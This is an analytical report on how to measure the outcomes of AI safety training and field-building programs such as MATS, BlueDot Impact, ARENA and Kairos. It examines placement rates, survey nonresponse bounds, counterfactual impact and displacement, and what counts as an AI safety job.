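# Measuring the outcomes of AI safety field-building and training programs

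## What do these programs do, and what would count as success?

AI safety field-building aims to bring more people into work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and to make them better at it. This work includes technical research on understanding and controlling AI models, as well as policy, governance and running organizations. Employers include nonprofits such as Redwood Research, public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and the safety teams of AI companies. The field is small. BlueDot Impact, a large provider of introductory courses, estimates that a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. Field-building programs include student groups, courses, bootcamps, fellowships and career advising, and philanthropic donors pay for most of them. Donors and organizers want to know how many participants would have entered the field without the program.

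### The kinds of program

University groups and reading groups are the least formal programs. Students meet regularly, read about AI risk and get to know people who already work on it. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, joined a reading group that the Harvard AI Safety Team ran and made most of his close friends there. His story is in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the main funder of these programs. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that started in mid-2024, funds such groups through its Pathfinder program and pairs their organizers with mentors. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100.

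Introductory courses teach the main arguments and research areas to people who may be new to both. BlueDot Impact began as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, and 400 people took its first AI safety course a year later, according to its *About us* page. Participants study online in cohorts, and most start with a general course on AI strategy before specializing.

Bootcamps teach skills quickly and in person. At ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, in London), participants work in pairs through coding exercises on how language models function, how to train systems with rewards, and how to test models for dangerous behavior. They spend the final week on a small research project. ML4Good (2026) runs a much shorter residential bootcamp, with one track for technical people and another for governance and strategy.

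In a research fellowship, an experienced researcher supervises each participant on a real project for weeks or months. MATS, in Berkeley and London, is the largest by its own account. SPAR, which Kairos runs, supports far more people per round and spends less on each. LASR Labs works from the same London building as ARENA, and ERA (formerly CERI) runs a summer fellowship. The AI company Anthropic also has a fellowship. Most research fellowships require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning (Larkin, 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*).

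In career advising, an adviser talks with someone about their plans and may introduce them to people in the field. There is no curriculum or cohort. The best-known provider is 80,000 Hours. Neel Nanda, who now does research at Google DeepMind, had a call with one of its advisers as a student. He recalls that it stopped him from wanting certainty before he tried anything, and gave him contacts who showed him what the work looked like.

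| Program | Length | Size | What participants receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact courses | 25–40 hours online, in one week or part-time | Over 10,000 people so far, some of them in biosecurity | Free teaching |
| ML4Good, summer 2026 | 8 days | Four bootcamps | All costs |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 4–5 weeks | About 30 people | Housing, food and travel; no stipend |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks, then 6–12 more months for over 80% of fellows | About 120 fellows in a typical recent cohort | $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, housing, meals and travel |
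| SPAR, from Kairos | One round at a time | Well over 500 mentees expected, from 6,000 applications | Supervision by a mentor |
| Anthropic's fellowship | 4 months | Several cohorts | $3,850 a week in the US and about $15,000 a month for computing |

The MATS cohort size comes from the alumni analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?*, and the Anthropic fellowship terms come from Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*.

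People often pass through several of these programs. ARENA advertises that its alumni have become MATS scholars and LASR participants, and Kaufman went from the Harvard group to MATS and then to Redwood. Three or four programs can therefore count the same person as an alum, so adding up their alumni counts overstates how much the field has grown.

### The money

Much of the funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its 11-person capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, for conferences and other projects as well as training. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* defends spending on this scale by arguing that a little time spent on recruiting can bring another person into the field for their whole career.

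This dependence is clearest at MATS. The cash donations listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency* total about $20.9 million for 2025, of which about $20.0 million came from Coefficient Giving and the allied Good Ventures Foundation. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. BlueDot Impact reports raising $71 million in total and has awarded $12.6 million in grants. The bootcamps are much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, which reproduces the funder's record, lists £845,790 (about $1.04 million) for ARENA in January 2025. An undated entry in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $140,382 for ML4Good.

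Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, put the cost of each extra fellow at $40,800 when he was raising money for 2026. The figure seems to leave out the extension, since six months of its $7,680 monthly stipend alone come to about $46,000. Either way, the cost of each additional researcher also depends on how many fellows become researchers because of the program.

### From application to reduced risk

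Every program relies on roughly the same chain of events. Someone hears of it and applies, the organizers admit them, they attend and learn something, they take a job in the field, they do useful research or policy work there, and that work makes a catastrophe less likely. Organizers describe success at different points in this chain. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, from its early years, defines success as identifying and supporting people who could have a very large impact. ARENA's four goals are to find good participants, teach them, connect them with the existing community and speed up their move into the field.

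The early steps, such as applications and attendance, are easy to observe. Kairos knows that applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and the organizers of any program know who attended. Learning is harder to observe, though a test or survey before and after a course can measure some of it.

Outsiders can see most of the jobs that participants take, because people announce them. Kairos had an AI agent search for its past participants' current jobs, then checked each match by hand. It found around 80 people in full-time roles at organizations it considers core to AI safety. Evaluators must first decide which employers count. Kairos chose a fairly strict standard, whereas BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" and does not define an impactful role alongside the claim.

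A placement rate is the share of a stated group of graduates who hold a job that counts as AI safety work on a stated date. Its meaning is unclear without the group, the date and the rule for what counts. The date matters as much as the employer. More than 80% of MATS fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months with a stipend, so six months after the ten-week program, most fellows would be in full-time AI safety work that MATS itself pays for. BlueDot Impact's career transition grants, of $20,000 to $200,000, raise the same problem.

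Research also leaves a public record. MATS counts over 200 publications by its people, with more than 12,300 citations. Determining whether the papers are good, and whether anyone used them to make a system safer, takes expert judgment and often years. Nobody can directly observe whether the research reduced risk, because that would require tracing the absence of a catastrophe to a training program.

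Even the direction of that last link is disputed. A commenter on the Kairos announcement asked how Kairos would keep the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. The organizer of a university group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome, and that safety is more neglected, so training one safety researcher along with one who makes AI more capable is probably still worthwhile. The commenter, unconvinced, asked whether a program that trains equal numbers of both would speed up or slow down AI progress if the current speed of that progress requires nine researchers making AI more capable for every safety researcher. The answer depends on a judgment about how much each kind of researcher matters, which alumni data cannot provide. Most evaluations therefore track alumni only as far as their jobs and use those as a proxy for everything that follows.

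### One person, two outcomes

Suppose an evaluator settles on an outcome and a date, for example whether someone holds an AI safety job eighteen months after applying. Let Y equal 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the person attends the program, and Y(0) for the outcome if the same person does not. The effect of the program on that person is

Y(1) − Y(0).

The effect is 1 if the person joined the field because of the program, 0 if they would have ended up in the same position without it, and −1 if they would have joined but the program put them off.

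For each applicant, evaluators can observe either Y(1), the outcome with the program, or Y(0), the outcome without it, but never both. They observe Y(1) for graduates and Y(0) for rejected applicants. Better alumni tracking can't solve this problem, because it only measures Y(1) more accurately.

For a group of graduates, the placement rate is the average of Y(1), and the program's average effect is that rate minus the average of Y(0). Suppose 70 of 100 graduates hold AI safety jobs. If 60 of them would have found such jobs without the program, its effect is 10 percentage points; if only 10 would have, its effect is 60 points. The published placement rate would be 70% in either case. To estimate the average of Y(0), an evaluator needs a comparison group of people who closely resemble the graduates but did not attend. An audit of 17 programs in September 2026 found that none had published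 such a comparison.

Y(0) may also reflect other training. Someone who misses a place at ARENA may go to ML4Good, or study ARENA's material alone with help from its Slack group for self-study. The more programs there are, the better the alternatives to any one of them, and the smaller that program's effect. The programs could therefore have a large effect together even if closing any one of them would change little, which is a problem for a funder who decides on one grant at a time.

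### Four ways to benefit

The most obvious benefit is an additional entrant, a person who works in AI safety because of the program and otherwise would not. Nanda expected to go into finance by default and nearly accepted an offer from Jane Street, a trading firm. But he names many influences, including a summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, the call with 80,000 Hours and three internships. He may well have entered the field because of these influences together, and would still have entered it if any one of them had been missing.

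Acceleration is how much sooner a program leads someone to take a step they would have taken anyway. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guesses that the people around her at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. In the notation above, acceleration gives an effect of 1 at an early date and 0 at a later one, so it can look like an additional entrant or no effect, depending on the date chosen. Kairos reports that its most promising participants now begin to have an impact within 5 to 9 months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes most of the change to participants' stronger sense of urgency. If that is right, such people would also move faster without Kairos, and the shorter delay does not measure how much its programs accelerate anyone.

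A program can also improve the work of someone who was already committed. Marius Hobbhahn was doing AI safety research on a personal grant before he joined MATS. He says the fellowship gave him time to develop a research agenda and helped him find his first colleagues, and that Apollo Research, which he later founded, would not exist without it. A yes-or-no measure of whether he works in AI safety would show no effect. Averages can also mislead, as his case shows, because a few people may account for much of the total impact. Kairos assumes this is so, and for SPAR it concentrates on roughly the top tenth.

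The remaining benefit goes to employers, because staff at a competitive program have already read the applications and watched people work, which saves hiring managers from doing it. Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons so that organizations can share what they know about promising participants, with the participants' consent. Screening has value even if every participant would have found the same kind of job without the program. In that case, an evaluator would have to look for the benefit in employers' hiring costs, since the graduates' careers would be the same.

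The people quoted here come from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which acknowledges that they are to some extent cherry-picked. Their examples show that each kind of benefit can plausibly occur, but not how often.

### Two questions about every placement

Maya, a hypothetical software engineer at a bank, completes a ten-week fellowship and six months later is testing AI models at a safety nonprofit. The fellowship records one placement, but that record doesn't show whether she would have got there anyway or whether the nonprofit would have filled the job just as well with someone else.

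The table shows what the field gains under different answers.

| | An equally good runner-up would have taken the job | The job would have stood empty |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fellowship, Maya stays at the bank | Nothing, unless the runner-up finds another job in the field that would have stood empty | One more researcher |
| Without the fellowship, Maya enters the field nine months later | Next to nothing | About nine months of Maya's work |

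Maya's entry in the alumni records is the same in all four cases. In the top left cell, she is right to say that the fellowship changed her life, and a survey of graduates would record a success, but her placement is displacement because an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken the job. Real cases are less clear-cut, since the runner-up may be only slightly weaker or may do equally valuable work elsewhere.

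How often displacement happens depends on whether the field is short of people or short of jobs. MATS presents AI risk as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems, which would put most placements in the right-hand column. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the largest gap had shifted from researchers to generalists, the people who run projects and organizations, and MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders. If Kairos is right, training another junior researcher is more likely to displace someone than training an organizer. Founders are a separate case. Hobbhahn didn't fill an existing vacancy and created jobs for others, though his organization still had to draw its staff and money from somewhere.

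Maya can at least give an opinion on whether she would have got there anyway. She can't know who came second for her job, so an evaluator would have to ask the nonprofit that hired her.

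## Where do graduates of the research fellowships and bootcamps work?

Programs find out where their graduates work by surveying them or looking them up online, usually on LinkedIn. They need this information before they can ask whether graduates would have got their jobs without the program. Reported placement rates range from 15% to 95%. Most of that spread seems to come from differences in whom the organizers counted, when they looked and which jobs they accepted as AI safety work, so the rates are a poor guide to which program works best.

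### Surveys and profile searches

A survey can collect details that a public profile rarely contains, such as whether an engineer at an AI company works on safety or on products, or when a researcher's contract ends. But many alumni don't answer, and those who work in AI safety are probably more likely to reply, because they still know the organizers and have good news to share. Someone who has gone back to banking may not open the email, or may no longer use that address. Surveys therefore tend to overstate placement, and can overstate it by a lot when few people reply.

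Organizers can get nearly everyone to answer a survey on the last day of the program, but most participants haven't had time to find a job by then. ML4Good asks participants before the bootcamp to commit to completing surveys afterward. This takes almost no effort, though ML4Good doesn't have them sign anything.

An evaluator can search LinkedIn for everyone who mentions the program and note where they work now, without needing alumni to cooperate. This reaches people who would ignore an email, but it misses those who have no profile or never mention the program. It is hard to guess whether these omissions make the placement rate too high or too low. Someone who has left the field may drop the fellowship from her profile because her new employer doesn't care about it, which raises the rate, while someone who works on security for a government may have no public profile, which lowers it. Job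 titles are also vague, since some AI companies give the same title to most of their researchers and engineers.

Both kinds of record go out of date. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 former fellows and their employers as examples of people working to reduce risks from advanced AI. It lists Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, but according to her profile on the same page, she now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA has supported more than 200 fellows and chose these 27 because they had relevant jobs, so the list can't be used to calculate a placement rate.

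### The MATS survey of 2024

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. MATS published its response rate, but the September 2026 audit found that only two of 17 programs had done so.

A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni in total, so about 85 did not answer. Among those who did, 78% is 56 people. If none of the 85 silent alumni worked on alignment, the placement rate for the whole group was 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them did, it was 141 out of 157, or 90%. More generally, if r is the share of alumni who answer and p is the placement rate among those who answer, the rate for all alumni lies between

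r × p and r × p + (1 − r).

The gap between the two ends is 1 − r, the share of people who did not answer, which is 54 percentage points here. Surveying more cohorts would not narrow the gap if the response rate stayed the same.

Neither end of the range is realistic, since it would be strange if all or none of the nonrespondents had left the field. If they were half as likely as the respondents to work on alignment, about 33 of the 85 would do so, and the overall rate would be 57%. A majority of all 157 alumni would be working on alignment if at least 23 of the 85 (27%) were. That seems likely for people who had competed for a place in an alignment program, so it is reasonable to believe that more than half of these alumni worked on alignment in 2024. The survey gives much weaker support to the claim that more than three quarters did.

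MATS could have narrowed the range by looking up the 85 people who did not reply to its survey, which would have taken a few days. The survey would still have supplied the details about those who did reply.

ML4Good took another approach in its impact assessment, published in September 2026. It chose its outcome measures before sending out its alumni survey, published the response rate, and extrapolated from the alumni who answered to those who did not. Extrapolation produces a single number that is easier to use than a range, but its accuracy depends on an assumption about the alumni who did not answer. The range needs no such assumption, so readers benefit from having both.

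### The MATS survey of 2025

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?* covers 106 of them, all from people whose latest cohort was 4.0 or later, because MATS can match those cohorts to application records. If most of the other 17 came from the earliest cohorts, the analysis leaves out the people who have had the longest time to leave the field.

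The page has no byline, but it is almost certainly an internal MATS analysis posted online in the summer of 2026 or later, because it uses MATS's own application data and is part of planning for the autumn 2026 cohort. That makes it the newest MATS analysis of alumni outcomes, though its data are a year old.

| Latest cohort | Respondents | At an AI safety organization | At a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
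| 4.0 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 83% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 94% | 100% |

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. The rows add up to 101 of 106 respondents (95%) at an AI safety organization and 86 (81%) at a frontier lab.

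The written takeaways below this table do not match it. According to the first takeaway, 50–80% or more of respondents in each cohort work at an AI safety nonprofit or for-profit, but every cohort in the table is at 83% or higher. The takeaway may leave out government and universities, but the page has no explanation for the difference. Another takeaway ranks connections and credentials above skills as reasons for MATS's impact, although respondents named skills most often.

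The column for frontier labs is harder to believe. It lists all 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 at a frontier lab, and 17 of them are also listed at an AI safety organization, so the two categories must overlap almost completely. It also lists 13 of the 15 respondents from cohort 8.0 at a frontier lab, although that cohort ran in summer 2025 and its members were still in the program or had just finished when they answered. These figures are surprising given earlier results. When MATS followed up with 18 fellows about five months after its spring 2024 extension, most had wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and had joined one. Hiring may have picked up since then, but the column probably measures something other than current employment, so it is safest to ignore it.

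The column for AI safety organizations has a similar problem with dates. Of the 106 respondents, 63 belong to cohorts 7.0 to 8.1, which started in 2025, and many of them would still have been in the paid extension. (The cohorts ending in .1 appear to be the extensions.) But these recent fellows don't explain the high rate, since 41 of the 43 respondents from older cohorts were also at AI safety organizations.

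The better explanation is probably who chose to answer. The survey was opt-in, and according to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to take part, so the results are an upper bound on what MATS achieves. The analysis gives no response rate, but MATS had about 450 fellows by then, so about 27% answered if it invited all of them. Applying the same bounds as before, and treating the 17 omitted responses as unknown, between 22% and 99% of all fellows could have been at AI safety organizations. The rise from 78% in 2024 to 95% in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that MATS's placement improved. The question also changed between the two surveys, from the kind of work someone did to the kind of organization they worked for.

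### The 80% in MATS's advertising

Applicants are more likely to see a third figure, 80%. When MATS advertised its ninth cohort, it claimed that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other employers. MATS used the same cutoff when it advertised its summer 2026 program on a mailing list for language-technology researchers. But it left the cutoff out when it advertised that program on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people interested in AI safety look for opportunities. There, MATS gave a total of 446 fellows and then wrote that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security.

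The Forum advert implies that about 357 of 446 people had such jobs. The other two adverts sensibly leave out recent graduates, so they support that number only if the 2025 graduates did as well as the earlier ones. MATS probably changed the figure's meaning by accident while editing.

### The LinkedIn dataset

One outside count, Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, covers 647 people from nine fellowships, whom Clay found through LinkedIn profiles that mention the fellowship. MATS accounts for 218 of them, GovAI for 118 and ERA for 84. The others come from Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS (which recruits researchers with doctorates from other fields), the Tarbell fellowship for journalists and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Clay chose programs he thought could lead directly to a job. The dataset includes people who were still in a fellowship when he collected it.

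Clay estimates that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, mostly for nonprofits. He made the estimate quickly during a summer project, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who counted. When a commenter found the figure surprisingly high, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He asks readers to treat the result as rough.

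The share of alumni the dataset covers depends on when it was compiled. The September 2026 audit dates it to January 2024, which is almost certainly too early. At that time about 157 people had been through MATS's first four cohorts and a fifth was just starting, so Clay would have needed a profile for practically everyone who had ever attended MATS to find 218. Late 2025 or early 2026 fits much better. By then MATS had about 450 fellows and ERA had more than 200, so his profiles cover a little under half of each program.

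If Clay found half of all alumni and 80% of those work in AI safety, the rate for all alumni is between 40% and 90%, nearly the same range as for the 2024 MATS survey. Clay's 80%, MATS's 80% and the survey's 78% are not independent, so their agreement doesn't confirm the rate. A third of Clay's profiles are from MATS, and each method probably has trouble finding people who left the field. Still, a search and a survey miss people for different reasons, so the similar numbers are somewhat reassuring.

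Clay's data are more useful for tracking movement between programs, because he only needed to read which fellowships people listed. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, including 72 who did one after the fellowship that brought them into the dataset. Going on to another fellowship was most common at ERA, where 17 of 84 fellows (20%) did so, and at Talos, where 12 of 62 (19%) did. At MATS, 15 of 218 (7%) did. Clay finds it surprising that more than a tenth of people repeat a stage that is supposed to lead to a job. One commenter was less worried, arguing that a fellowship is funding and mentorship for a career change, and that some people need six months of that instead of three.

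Second fellowships complicate placement rates in the same way as MATS's extension, because the work is full-time but a training program pays for it. Clay probably undercounts the overlap between programs, since he thinks people often leave less competitive programs off their profiles.

### Which jobs count

A program's placement rate depends on whether it counts alumni who have ever worked in the field or only those who work there now. LASR Labs tells applicants that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". Taken literally, this would include someone who spent six months at a safety nonprofit and then returned to software engineering, so the rate wouldn't fall when alumni leave the field. LASR's groups have only 12 to 16 people, so one person's job can change a group's rate by 6 to 8 percentage points.

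Talos, a European fellowship for people going into AI policy, reports 70% in a donation appeal and gives the underlying numbers, 58 of 83. Neither organization had published an impact report by September 2026, so these figures come from material meant to attract applicants or donors. The figures may still be accurate, but organizations have a strong incentive to choose the most flattering of several reasonable definitions in such material.

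MATS has also broadened its description of the relevant work. The 2024 survey reported work on alignment, while the later adverts refer to AI safety or security, which can include protecting AI systems from theft and attack. The broader category may better describe what MATS now teaches, since its fellows include people working on policy and security, but it also makes the newer figure easier to reach than the older one.

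Some evaluators classify people by employer, which is easy to check but often misleading. ERA's 27 examples include people at Harvard University, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a large think tank in Washington) and a magazine. Most staff at those places do nothing related to AI safety, so classifying by employer would either leave these alumni out or count everyone who works there. Kairos avoids overcounting by using a strict list of core organizations, but its count is probably too low because it misses people who do safety work elsewhere.

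Jobs at frontier labs are the most contentious. The labs employ some of the best-known safety researchers, who can study the most capable models before anyone outside has access, but they also build the systems that the field worries about. A commenter on Clay's post called the share of alumni at frontier labs the biggest unanswered question and asked how many worked on making models more capable. Clay estimated that around 30 fellows, or 4.5%, were at frontier labs and not explicitly on a safety team, but he had not broken this down by company or role.

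People disagree about which jobs at AI labs help with safety. Some would not count anyone at a frontier lab as a success, on the grounds that even safety work makes the lab's products easier to sell. Others would count only people on safety teams. A few might also count people outside those teams if they expect them to influence the company's decisions. It is also not always clear which work within a lab is safety work. People in the field still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human ratings, has been good or bad for safety, so they could disagree about whether a graduate who worked on it has helped or done harm.

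Whether frontier labs count as AI safety organizations can have a large effect on the rate. If the frontier-lab column in the 2025 MATS table were correct, excluding the labs would cut the number of graduates at AI safety organizations from 101 of 106 to at most 20. Because of the problems with that column, the real effect is surely much smaller, but it can't be calculated from the figures MATS has published. Separate counts for nonprofits, governments, safety teams at labs and other lab roles would let readers apply their own rule.

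### Bootcamps

Much less is known about the graduates of bootcamps. ARENA ran its sixth program in September and October 2025 and surveyed all 27 participants on the last day. Four had confirmed offers of full-time technical AI safety work starting within four months. Another had found a part-time role, which they attributed to ARENA, and at least two others were going through recruitment processes. Fifteen were applying for AI safety jobs and eight planned to.

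ARENA's four of 27 (15%) is not comparable to the much higher rates that the fellowships publish, because ARENA asked people who had just finished a course, while MATS's best-known figure covers people who had finished at least most of a year earlier. ARENA's figure may also overstate what changed during the five-week course, since some offers went to people continuing work they already did. At least one participant was an alignment researcher before the program began.

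Four months may also be too soon to expect a bootcamp graduate to have a job. ARENA's graduates often do a research fellowship before looking for a permanent job. Clay found seven people with a direct link between ARENA and MATS, in a dataset that includes MATS but not ARENA. For graduates who take that route, the outcome ARENA cares about may not be visible for 18 months or more.

Most of the ARENA report is therefore about what participants learned and how they felt. Their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.7 to 8.4 out of 10, and their confidence in testing language models rose from about 4 to 7.0. These gains are plausible for an intensive course, but they are self-ratings, and some participants said they hadn't realized at the start how little they knew. None of this shows where anyone works. The program ended a year ago, and with only 27 people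 to trace, ARENA could find out in a day or two.

### The figures side by side

Where a program did not publish a percentage, the table gives one calculated from its counts.

| Source | Placement rate | Who is in the group | Response or coverage | What counts | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey | 78% | 72 respondents from the first four cohorts | 46% | Working on alignment | 2024 |
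| *Where do MATS alumni go?* | 95% | 106 respondents from cohort 4.0 onward | No rate given; about 27% if MATS invited everyone | Self-reported job at an AI safety organization | Third quarter of 2025 |
| MATS adverts | 80% | Graduates before 2025 in two adverts, all alumni in another | None given with the figure | Working in AI safety or security | For programs in 2026 |
| *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* | About 80% | 647 people from nine fellowships | Just under half for MATS and ERA | Clay's own judgment | Probably late 2025 or early 2026 |
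| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni, with no number given | None given with the figure | Has gone on to AI safety or security | Undated |
| Talos | 70% | 58 of 83 alumni | None given with the figure | Talos's own count | Undated |
| ARENA | 15% | 27 participants | 100% | Confirmed full-time technical job within four months | Last day of the program, October 2025 |

The differences in the second column don't justify ranking LASR above Talos or MATS far above ARENA, because no two programs used the same rule, date and group. The figures for MATS alone range from 78% to 95%. The row with complete coverage gives outcomes that were recorded too early to be informative.

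Most graduates of MATS, the largest fellowship, were probably still working in AI safety when last checked, though this relies on assumptions about people who didn't answer or couldn't be found. There is less evidence for the smaller fellowships and almost none for the bootcamps. For a funder, learning what happened to the missing graduates matters more than making the published rates more precise. A program would learn more by spending a few days tracing them than by running another survey of the alumni who readily reply.

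## How many people do introductory courses and university groups bring into the field?

Fellowships mostly train people who already want to work on AI safety. Introductory courses and university groups reach people earlier, sometimes when they have only just heard of the subject, so they have a better chance of bringing in people who would not otherwise have joined the field. They are also harder to evaluate, because most participants never take a job in the field, and those who do may need several years and two or three more programs first. The best-documented case is a course that BlueDot Impact ran in 2022. Two years later, 123 of the 342 people admitted were working on AI safety, and BlueDot Impact believes that at most 20 of the 123 would otherwise have been doing something else.

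### Funnels

A funnel is a count of how many people remain at each step between hearing about a program and working in the field. For a course, the usual steps are hearing of it, applying, getting a place, finishing, taking a next step such as a fellowship, and taking a job. If N₁ is the number who hear of the course and N₆ the number who end up with jobs, the overall rate is the product of the rates at each stage:

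N₆/N₁ = (N₂/N₁) × (N₃/N₂) × (N₄/N₃) × (N₅/N₄) × (N₆/N₅).

Suppose 10,000 people see an advert, 500 apply, 300 get a place, 180 finish, 60 take a next step and 30 take jobs in AI safety. The rates from each stage to the next are 5%, 60%, 60%, 33% and 50%, which multiply to 0.3%. The organizers could truthfully describe those 30 people as 0.3% of the people they reached, 6% of applicants, 10% of those admitted, 17% of graduates or 50% of those who took a next step.

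Rates for each stage help organizers see where they lose people. For funders, the most useful rate is usually the one among everyone admitted, since a program starts spending money on people at admission. That rate is also the hardest to manipulate. A course can raise the rate among its graduates by losing less committed students, without placing any more people. BlueDot Impact now disbands discussion groups with low attendance so that participants always have engaged peers. This is sensible teaching, but it probably means that those who finish are more committed, on average, than those who started.

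Rates calculated per applicant depend heavily on publicity. When applications to SPAR more than doubled this year, Kairos noticed that many of the new ones were weaker. Jobs per applicant would have fallen even if SPAR had placed as many people as before.

The formula also assumes that everyone passes through the stages in order, and people often don't. Someone can drop out of a course in its second week and still join a safety nonprofit a year later.

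### BlueDot Impact's 2022 course

In January 2022, BlueDot Impact ran its alignment course for the second time, using a curriculum by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. It received 450 applications and offered 342 places. Applicants sent a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience in AI safety and their career plans. Based on these applications, staff judged that 18 of the 342 people offered places were already working on AI safety.

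In 2024 BlueDot Impact looked up each of its 342 students from 2022 on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and it also surveyed alumni. It concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time. It reports this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%. Elsewhere it says it had 400 participants in 2022, which would make the rate 31%. The larger number may be rounded up, or may include people other than these students.

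BlueDot Impact searched for everyone who got a place, which is a better design than an opt-in survey like the ones MATS ran. If it counted people it couldn't find as working elsewhere, its figure of 123 is too low. But "signs of AI safety-motivated work" is a loose test, since a blog post about alignment may only reflect a hobby, and the staff who applied the test had an interest in the result.

The table shows how the rate changes with the starting group and with the people counted as successes.

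| Starting group | People | All 123 working on AI safety in 2024 | The 105 who weren't in 2022 | The 20 with no earlier interest in such a career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 450 | 27% | 23% | 4% |
| Offered a place | 342 | 36% | 31% | 6% |
| Offered a place, not yet in the field | 324 | Does not apply | 32% | 6% |

The figures in the first row are minimums, because BlueDot Impact didn't trace the applicants it turned down. The table has no row for people who finished the course, because staff didn't systematically record attendance in 2022. Some of the 123 may have hardly attended.

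The last column comes from the applications. Of the 105 people who had entered the field since 2022, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and either intended to do something else or had no career plans. After comparing those plans with what the 20 went on to do and with their survey answers, BlueDot Impact wrote that "most of the 20" would not be working in AI safety without the course. In the conclusion of the same analysis, it credits the course with all 20. "Most" could be as few as 11, so by BlueDot Impact's judgment the course produced 11 to 20 additional entrants, or 3–6% of the people it admitted.

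It would help to know how many of the 342 started the course with no interest in such a career. If 40 did, the course coincided with a change of direction for half of them, which would be remarkable, but if 200 did, it was only one in ten. BlueDot Impact has the application forms and could publish the number.

The other 85 already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot Impact claims that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, but doesn't estimate how much sooner.

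Three weeks after publishing the analysis, BlueDot Impact used the result in its *Case for Support*, which sought $5 million. The document repeats the rise from 5% to 37% and lists what the course did for these graduates, such as motivating them and showing them opportunities, but it leaves out the split between the 20 and the 85. It also describes the 123 as being in "impactful AI safety roles", while the analysis had claimed only that they worked on AI safety roughly full-time. A donor who read only the fundraising document could easily have credited the course with the whole rise.

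### What the rise includes

A before-and-after comparison subtracts the number working in the field in 2022 from the number in 2024, which isn't the same as the effect of the course. If A is the number in the field in 2024, B the number in 2022, and C the unknown number who would have been there in 2024 without the course, then

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B).

The left side is the 105. On the right, A − C is the effect of the course and C − B is the change that would have happened anyway. Counting people before and after gives only the sum of the two.

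C − B was probably large, because the field grew quickly in those two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and newspapers and governments began paying much more attention to AI. The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, a year later. Some BlueDot Impact alumni have worked there, in jobs that didn't exist when the 2022 course began. BlueDot Impact wrote in 2024 that graduates had "far more opportunities" than before. Someone who wanted an alignment job in January 2022 but couldn't find one might well have found one by 2024 without taking a course. Even some of the 20 with other plans could have become interested in AI risk through the news.

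Two years is also long enough for a student to finish a degree and start work, or for someone to go through another program. If a graduate of the course later went to MATS and then got a job, the rise includes whatever MATS contributed. BlueDot Impact also changed how it counted, from using application forms for 2022 to searching the web and surveying alumni for 2024, so the second count may include people the first would have missed.

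The 85 matter more to the result than the 20. Suppose a share x of them would have been in the field by early 2024 without the course. Then the number of people the course had added by that date is

(11 to 20) + 85 × (1 − x).

If all 85 would have joined the field anyway, the course added 11 to 20 people. If 80% would have, it added 28 to 37, and if 60% would have, 45 to 54. Some of these extra people would have joined a year or two later without the course. The 85 had already decided that they wanted to join a field that then grew fast, so a high percentage seems more likely than a low one, and the course probably added a few dozen people at most. That would still be a good result for a part-time course that cost about £440 a student.

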